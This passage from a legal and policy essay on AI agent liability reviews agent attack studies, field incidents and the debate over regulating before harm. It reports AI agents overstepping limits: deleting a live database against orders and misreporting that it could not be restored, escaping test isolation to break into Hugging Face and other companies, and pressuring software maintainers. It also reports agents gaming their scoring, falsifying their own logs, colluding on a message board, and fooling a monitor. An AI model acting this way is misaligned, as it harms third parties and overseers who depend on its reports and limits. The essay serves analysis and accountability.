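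More recent simulations cover far more situations but have the same limitation. The University of Maryland's *Study: Future AI Needs Stronger Safeguards* describes a simulator with thousands of decision-making scenarios. In it, agents under pressure treated safety measures as obstacles, and some copied themselves onto other people's computers. Developers can use such results to decide what to test for, but can learn little from them about how often a deployed system would face those pressures.

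*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) does measure rates, by running set attacks against OpenClaw and five related agents. Two of its categories show how much the results vary:

| Agent | Attacks that gained initial access | Attacks that obtained credentials, such as passwords |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenClaw | 18% | 0% |
| KimiClaw | 27% | 14% |
| ArkClaw | 9% | 21% |
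| QClaw | 27% | 86% |
| AutoClaw | 64% | 57% |
| MaxClaw | 0% | 7% |

Such a comparison could help a claimant. If one agent resists attacks that usually succeed against a closely related one, the second agent's developer will find it harder to argue that nothing safer was feasible. But the exact percentages are consistent with samples of only 11 attacks in the first category and 14 in the second. If OpenClaw failed 2 of 11 tests, its true failure rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 52%. A score of zero in 14 tests is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

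Even a large sample would measure only how often the chosen attacks succeed. Like an incident count, that rate does not show how likely harm is in ordinary use, which also depends on how often people attack real agents and how much damage a successful attack does.

### What has changed with later models

The basic weakness shown in *Agents of Chaos* has not disappeared in newer models. *AutoRedClaw*, an October 2026 study, tested automated attacks that try to plant lasting false instructions in an agent's files, much as the tester with the shared document did to Ash. On OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded in 23% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the type of file, with 30 cases for each combination. The four models included GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in at least 73% of cases for every type of file.

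Later evidence weakens the February finding that agents mostly wait for instructions. Scientific American reports that in an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a genuine open-source project. It looked up the people who maintain the project, invented online personas and pressed one of the maintainers to approve the code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took a couple of unauthorized actions.

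Ash's worst mistakes came from giving in to insistent people, and its false reports look more like confusion than concealment. The Mythos 5 agent pursued a plan over several steps and hid what it had done, which makes it harder for an owner to notice the problem in time. The institute had not anticipated behavior this severe. Because the software project was real, the test also put third parties at risk, and an organization that runs such a test carelessly could also be sued.

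## What have AI agents done to people and companies outside the laboratory?

A field report is an account of what a system did in real use, from a victim, a user, an outside investigator or the company responsible. Four episodes from July 2025 to October 2026 have unusually detailed field reports. In the first two, an agent was working for an ordinary user. In the other two, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models, and the agents broke into the systems of companies unconnected to the tests.

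### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from plain-English instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, spent more than a week building an application with it and described his progress on X. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did so using Replit's rollback function.

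The facts come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and apologized, so the deletion itself is not in dispute. The lasting loss was small, mostly Lemkin's time. It would have been much larger if he had believed the agent and started rebuilding the records by hand.

It is still unclear why the agent did it. Many news stories quoted its explanation that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

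Lemkin was the user and the victim, and he had a contract with Replit, which puts him in a simpler legal position than the publisher in the mailbox example. He could also have pointed to a safer design, since Replit announced within days that it would separate the development database from the live one. American evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a later fix to prove fault, but allow it as proof that the fix was feasible if the defendant denies that.

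### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library maintained by volunteers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it because the project wanted human contributors for that task. The agent looked up his earlier work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened by AI. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes the post as an attempt "to coerce him into reversing the decision".

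Shambaugh described the incident on his own blog, and the code submission and the argument beneath it were public. He did not give in. He lost almost nothing measurable except the hours he spent responding, but anyone who searches for his name may find the accusation.

The main dispute is about how much a person directed the agent. Someone claiming to be its operator later wrote anonymously that they had left it largely unsupervised and had not told it to attack anyone. Outsiders can't easily check this. If the operator did order the post, this is an ordinary case of one person using software to attack another. If not, Shambaugh would have to argue that the operator was careless to let the agent publish blog posts unsupervised.

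Either claim would be difficult. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and American courts usually treat an accusation of prejudice as opinion. Negligence law rarely compensates distress alone, as the case of the New Jersey vegetarians showed. He would also need the operator's name before he could sue.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well agents running on two of its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards used in its products and meant to isolate the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped through a flaw in an internal software service and found login credentials that other people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used those credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where companies and researchers share AI models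 and datasets.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained working credentials and some internal data, and one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents also used accounts at four other services, and puts the number of hostile actions at roughly 17,600.

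Hugging Face's losses are easier to list than to price. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it replaced credentials, tightened access to its servers, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. The work was harder because, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, safety filters on commercial AI models blocked the malicious code, so the security team had to run an open model itself to analyze the attack. Much of this cost may count as purely financial loss, unless a court treats tampering with servers as damage to property.

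The best evidence about the agents' behavior comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, but once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. A developer that tested its agents one at a time could easily miss this group behavior.

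OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The researchers also report that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined it because they thought it would help the group.

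Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale and apparently aimed at the scoring program rather than at people. Even so, such tampering makes it harder to prove what an agent did. Ash gave false reports, but here some of the underlying records were unreliable too, so a court would need logs that the agents could not access.

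The investigators took no payment, but their investigation has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their text, although they say they noted every important removal. They did not check OpenAI's own report, which draws partly on their work, so the two accounts do not fully corroborate each other.

OpenAI's account is the only detailed one of the period before the break-in. In May, agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in unrelated training runs, and an internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the evaluation, and they advised that it could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal software service. The next day, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service,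 so they took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI was also slow to connect its tests with the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI realized that its agents were probably responsible. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cites public reports that about a week passed between the escape and this discovery, but by OpenAI's later chronology it was twelve days.

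Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters that he saw no malicious intent. His view may make a lawsuit between Hugging Face and OpenAI less likely, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI was careless.

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three outside companies. The model's task in each test was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

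In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and it continued even though it recognized that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

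The two companies that Anthropic was initially able to reach had noticed nothing. Without the review, they probably would not have known they had a claim against anyone.

In September, Anthropic revised its account in two ways that matter for liability. It reported that Opus 4.7 had done more damage than it had first disclosed, including downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It also disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

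Second, the company changed its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, which had been told they were in a simulation. In September it also blamed the models for recklessness and "biased reasoning" (reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue). The researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model usually attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

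The September explanation deserves more trust than the first because a company has little reason to replace a mild account of its own conduct with a harsher one. Still, nearly everything known about these intrusions comes from Anthropic, which has kept the victims anonymous. METR has agreed to investigate independently. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the incident monitor's entry from 1 September, gives the older explanation, that the test environments were misconfigured.

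The UK government's test of Mythos 5, in which an agent pressured a software maintainer, belongs to the same series. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. In Anthropic's first review, the rate was 6 in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Most of the difference probably arises because the UK institute deliberately connected its tests to the internet, while most of the runs that Anthropic reviewed presumably gave the model no way to reach it.

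On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and one of these was a police page about the case with a form for tips. The model wrote in the form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

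The police system flagged the fake murder tip as spam and nobody investigated it, so the measurable loss is negligible. Police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the discovery to 28 September, ten weeks after the submission, and Anthropic published its report on 9 October. The more serious criticism is therefore that Anthropic let a model use live websites without promptly checking what it submitted.

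Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with three other kinds of behavior, including running commands on other people's servers and getting around restrictions on paid data. Some cases involved federal, state or local government websites. The company says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip, but luck was part of the reason. If the model had described a real person from the neighborhood and a detective had believed it, an innocent person could have become a suspect.

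### Instructions, victims and tasks

| Episode | Who gave the instruction | Who was hurt | Was the act within the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The user, Lemkin | Lemkin himself | No, he had forbidden any changes |
| Software maintainer | An anonymous operator | A volunteer who had rejected the agent's code | Apparently not, if the operator's account is true |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face and account holders at other services | The test called for hacking, but not of outside companies |
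| Anthropic intrusions | Anthropic, using a partner's tests | Several outside companies | The test called for an attack, and the model chose real targets |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Philadelphia police, slightly | The instructions did not forbid forms, but nobody asked for a false witness |

Lemkin is the only victim who had chosen to use the agent. The others were third parties who could not have read a warning, backed up the right files or negotiated a better contract, so rules that rely on customers to protect themselves would not have helped them.

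The last column is relevant to what a careful company should have done. A one-sentence ban on submitting forms might well have prevented the police tip. Better instructions might also have helped with Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often in reruns that hinted it had no authorization. But the agent in Lemkin's case ignored a clear instruction, and the agents at Hugging Face got past technical barriers as well. "We told it not to" is a reasonable defense in some of these cases and a poor one in others, particularly if the defendant already knew that its agents disregarded such orders.

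There is no good evidence that a person wanted the harm in any of the five rows. This separates these episodes from the scams and deepfakes that fill the incident databases.

### Whether a test counts as deployment

OpenAI describes the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face as an internal prototype that it never meant to release. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a letter from 15 states, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. That is wrong if "released" means offered to customers, but accurate if it means that the model had gotten onto other companies' computers.

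It makes more sense to define deployment by what a system can reach than by whether anyone can buy it. For outsiders, a system that runs inside a company but has access to outside networks is already in use. Under this definition, the police tip is a clear case because Anthropic deliberately sent the model to live websites. The UK test is also a clear case. The other intrusions are harder to classify because the companies believed they had blocked internet access, but the damage to a victim's servers is the same whatever the tester believed. The simplest answer is to treat a model under test as deployed once its actions reach outsiders, and to consider the tester's precautions and mistaken beliefs when deciding fault.

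Whether an AI system was being tested or had been deployed hardly matters to a negligence claim, because the duty of care applies to testing like any other risky activity. A chemical company whose experimental compound leaks into a river cannot avoid liability because the compound was not yet for sale. The dispute would be over breach, meaning whether the AI company checked its network settings, watched the logs and stopped the test when alarms went off.

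Product liability requires a sale or distribution, so how a model is labelled could decide the case. Hugging Face could hardly bring such a claim over an internal prototype. The position is less clear for two of the other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) introduced Haiku 4.5 nine months before the false tip, and OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the Hugging Face attack. But the developers were running these models themselves, and OpenAI had removed the protections that its customers get. A court could reasonably decide that the test caused the harm, not the product on sale.

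When a developer tests its own agent, it is also the deployer, so it cannot use the common defense that a careless customer was at fault. It can still blame others, such as the partner that misconfigured a test, the maker of the flawed software or the people who left their passwords online.

Both companies say that their products have safeguards that the tests lacked. OpenAI found in a later experiment that its standard ChatGPT setup can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Anthropic says that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, although one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. These results are a good reason not to treat the break-ins as evidence of what an ordinary customer's agent will do. They help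 the companies less in a lawsuit over the tests themselves, because they show that effective precautions existed and that the developer had turned them off.

Developers have a serious reason to turn off a model's filters during tests, since they cannot learn how dangerous the model is while the filters are stopping it. If courts treated every test as a public release, companies might test less, and the dangers would appear first among customers. But holding companies liable for what escapes from a test need not discourage contained testing. Anthropic believes its intrusions would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

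The distinction matters most for statutes, because a law whose duties begin when a company releases a model would not cover any of the Hugging Face attack. Officials have so far paid little attention to this distinction. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the police tip, a White House task force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Members of Congress have also drafted bills on the subject. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued under existing public nuisance rules, which do not depend on whether anyone has sold a product.

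## How should recorded harm be weighed against harm that has not happened?

In most of the agent failures described so far, the victims lost some working hours or a set of passwords, or had to pay for an investigation. Many AI safety researchers expect far worse harm, the worst case being a system that nobody can bring back under control. Legislators have to decide how much proof of such a danger they need before they act.

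### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence the "evidence dilemma". A rule made too early may be useless or harmful, and may be hard to remove. Waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no policies.

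Other fields have the same problem, but it is worse with AI because capabilities improve from month to month while major laws take years. Tests before release are also poor predictors of how models behave in use. In one study the report cites, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Developers also hold much of the relevant information and have commercial reasons not to share it. The report was soon out of date, because it covers evidence published before December 2025 and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July.

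The dilemma matters more for some rules than for others. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a law requiring developers to log what their agents do will have wasted some storage and staff time, while a ban on a class of models will have deprived the public of whatever those models would have done. It seems sensible to demand more evidence for rules that impose greater burdens and are harder to undo.

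### The case for following demonstrated harm

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for being cautious about restricting AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, and people to stay in control of important decisions.

They call a risk "speculative" if further research could show that it was zero all along. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth at about 2%, but only because their measurements were imprecise, and better ones settled the question. They also classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, in which an advanced AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user with disastrous results. They do not classify nuclear war this way, because no measurement will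 settle in advance whether one will happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI catastrophe will happen, mainly because organizations don't trust a system with major tasks until it works reliably on minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before it ran a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject policy based on estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to calibrate them and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Restrictions can also backfire, because if only a few companies may build powerful models, more of the economy will depend on those models and share their flaws.

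The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that precaution is sometimes justified but argues that it needs stronger justification than a response to actual harm. It gives the example of encryption software, which the US government once restricted for fear that criminals would use it. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. The essay concedes that attackers can use a new capability without the slow organizational change that businesses must go through. In response, it proposes "resilience", which means making hospitals, power grids and other targets better able to withstand attacks, whatever their source.

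None of this is an argument against liability for harm that has already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor place the main responsibility for preventing accidents on deployers and developers. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, notes that their argument does not extend to laws about the harms of today's AI.

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen coauthors, including Narayanan, took a similar position. They wanted "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence, and they called for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. The group later proposed ways to collect that evidence, such as testing models before release, requiring large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers from legal action. It also acknowledged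 that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid AI progress, rejects "speculative risk" as a category. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that forecasters also disagree about the chance of nuclear war. On one forecasting site, a quarter of them put the chance of such a war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The paper also compares Narayanan and Kapoor to people who argued in early March 2020 that a global coronavirus pandemic was too speculative to worry about.

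The first objection is sound, since the risk of nuclear war also depends on discoverable facts, such as what a government is planning. The pandemic comparison is weaker because it was chosen with hindsight. It shows that waiting can be disastrous, but many alarming trends flatten out and people forget them.

According to its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let its evaluation continue despite several warning signs. This is a more practical problem for the argument about adoption, which assumes that companies react firmly to minor failures. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was still limited and that the attack prompted other developers to check their own tests. That reply is fair as long as the accidents that prompt such checks stay small.

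### The case against waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof helps whoever controls the evidence. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it. Much of the published research comes from companies that regulation would affect or from academics they have funded.

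Casper and colleagues also quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and set this beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI safety bill. They report that the Bommasani group's 2024 article did not list the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The group's later proposal does disclose such ties. The unlisted ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but the disclosure rules it led to would burden the same industry.

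The tobacco comparison only partly fits AI. Cigarettes were already killing people in 1965, whereas no AI company can be hiding proof of a catastrophe that has not occurred. But AI companies do hold the records of smaller failures. Anthropic, for example, discovered its models' intrusions only by searching its own test records. Because companies hold these records, there is a good case for requiring them to disclose what they find, but a much weaker case for banning their models.

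Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that ignorance can justify delaying substantive rules but not process rules, because process rules produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. Bengio and colleagues report that several jurisdictions, including China, the European Union and the United States, have since begun to introduce more.

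One of the fifteen measures would directly affect lawsuits by letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. This would help claimants show that a developer had taken less care than they did. None of the seven jurisdictions in the comparison had such a rule. Without a duty to keep these documents, companies have an incentive to write little down, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a danger may later persuade a jury. Ramakrishnan similarly fears that liability will discourage testing.

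The two camps hardly disagree about gathering evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor transparency requirements, reporting of harmful events, and whistleblower protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends that governments set up reporting by leading developers. The camps disagree mainly about rules that would stop a company from building or releasing an AI system.

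### When a small failure predicts a large one

People who favor earlier action often treat today's minor failures as instances of the same problems that would cause a disaster in a more capable system. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of concerns were "only theoretical until this year". The interview mentions early signs of deception and cheating in the most advanced models.

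A small failure is useful evidence about larger ones mainly if its cause will still be there when the stakes are higher. In the red-team study, Ash lacked a tool for deleting single emails. Such a tool is easy to add, so we can infer little about future agents from that flaw. But Ash also tended to obey people other than its owner. Nobody has a complete fix for that problem, and an agent that handled hospital records would probably share it.

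It also matters why the loss was small. Claude's false murder tip did little damage because of a police spam filter, which Anthropic had not built and could not rely on next time. A small loss is much more reassuring when the developer's own backup kept it small.

A repair may also close one route to harm without changing the system's behavior. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet within days of the company's first repair. Poor engineering explains why each route was open, but it doesn't explain why the agents kept looking for one.

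Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but instead scored points by circling forever and hitting the same targets. They think agents trained this way would be more useless than dangerous in the real world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to raise a score, so in this case a failure in a game did foreshadow real harm. But those agents were working without the usual safeguards, and many other oddities in early systems never led to harm. No one has counted such oddities, so it is unknown how often they lead to serious losses.

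Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger to show how a good record can mislead. Challenger exploded on its tenth flight, after nine successful ones. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle launches, so there was reason to worry even though the shuttle would have looked safe to anyone who counted only disasters. For AI, this suggests that a detailed account of one near miss can be worth more than a long list of completed tasks.

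A large loss may not require a more capable system. Bengio and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on the same model, a fault in it can affect all of them. If a faulty update made the mailbox agent delete files at 1,000 studios in the same week, and each deletion cost a client $48,000, as it did the publisher, the total loss would be $48 million. This forecast only multiplies a recorded loss. Predicting a permanent loss of human control also requires assuming that agents will learn to resist correction, and the mailbox case is no evidence of that.

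### Which earlier predictions have come true

Before 2025, researchers warned, largely on theoretical grounds, that AI systems might deceive people, cheat on their objectives and behave differently when tested. Those predictions have been fairly accurate. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In 2026, agents falsified records during the Hugging Face attack, and an agent running on Mythos 5 disguised what it had done to a software project.

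Predictions of catastrophe have not come true, but that is weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they examined lacked the capabilities for a lasting loss of control. The members of Congress who opposed the California bill in 2024 said there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons resulting from advanced models, and no mass-casualty weapon built with a model's help is publicly known today. However, in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. If no such weapons appear, that could mean either that the safeguards worked or that there was never a danger.

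This tally is rough, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others. But it suggests that forecasts of a model's behavior deserve more trust than forecasts of the resulting damage, which also depends on what access people give the model and how quickly they respond.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

Some critics focus on recorded harm for a political reason. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If warnings of extinction make people care less about scams or biased software, the victims have good reason to object.

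Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be. Only the third experiment asked for all three ratings.

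The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment showed no such difference, and people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and the immediate harms as more likely.

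These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim. However, they measured opinions after people had read a few headlines, not after years of news coverage, and the participants did not have to divide a budget or a legislative calendar. Testing whether legislators or research funders are distracted would require a different study. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

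People who want stricter rules may be more persuasive if they talk about recorded harm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that job disruption and damage to mental health raised more concern than extinction did. Several of the researchers work for campaigning or communications organizations, so the paper is mainly advice on persuasion, but its findings fit the Zurich results.

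### What tort law leaves to regulation

Tort law mostly requires proven harm, because damage is an element of negligence. A careless company that harms nobody usually owes nothing. Suppose the publisher had learned a month before the deletion that the studio's agent could erase its scans without approval. The publisher could have complained or moved its files, but it would have had no negligence claim.

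The US Supreme Court applied a similar principle to a consumer protection statute in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. Those whose reports it had sent to other businesses could recover damages in federal court, but another 6,332 could not, because their false alerts had stayed in the agency's files.

Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs. They can order a defendant to stop an activity that threatens imminent harm if money would not repair that harm, and California is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI. Some states also let people exposed to toxic chemicals recover the cost of medical checks before they fall ill. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a client whose files are handled by an unreliable AI agent.

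The threat of damages still deters carelessness before anyone is hurt, but that incentive is weak when victims never discover who harmed them, or when each loses too little to sue. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The incentive also fails when a disaster would cost more than the company owns, unless courts do as some scholars propose and raise damages in smaller cases to reflect the catastrophe that might have followed. Rules made in advance are most useful against these dangers.

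Near misses rarely lead to a lawsuit, so there is usually no claimant to demand the developer's records, even though those records may be the best available warning of a larger loss. Only a reporting duty would make developers disclose them regularly, and both camps already support reporting.

It will be harder to agree on substantive restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which evidence should trigger which response. For example, a legislature could require a developer to get a license before releasing a model if independent testers find that it can spread to other computers and resist removal. Someone who believes that no model will ever do this gives up very little by agreeing to the rule now.

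## How have courts treated deaths and false statements linked to chatbots?

Most early American rulings on AI and liability concern chatbots, and arise from suicides, killings or false statements about real people. Courts have decided very little about agents that delete files or break into servers. Nearly all of the chatbot rulings are preliminary. When a defendant asks for a case to be dismissed at the start, the judge decides whether the law would offer a remedy if the claimant's allegations were true, so a claimant who gets past that stage has not yet proved them. As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported a jury verdict over a chatbot-related death.

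### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters, and had grown attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. She alleged that the app's human-like design led her son to take its words too seriously and contributed to his death. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reproduces their last messages from the court's opinion. The boy asked what would happen if he came "home right now", and the character urged him to.

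Character Technologies replied that product liability law does not cover services or ideas, and some precedent supported this. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal court held that the game was not a product for the purposes of her claim, because the alleged harm came from its expressive content. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app's design.

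In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. She held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. She accepted that the conversations might have caused the boy's harm, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible. She also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. She allowed the claims against Google as a component supplier to proceed too.

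This distinction works well for some defects and badly for others. A company can add an age check without changing what the chatbot writes. A complaint that the character was too affectionate is much harder to classify, because the company could fix that only by changing what the character writes. Judge Conway did not have to say how much of Garcia's case fell on each side of the distinction, and a jury might have been unable to separate the two.

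She also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment "at this stage", leaving the question open. Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represented Garcia, overstated the ruling when it said that the outputs are not protected speech, and Courthouse News reported it in similar terms. According to WUFT (2025), a Florida public broadcaster, she also found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive whatever speech the chatbots produce. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately.

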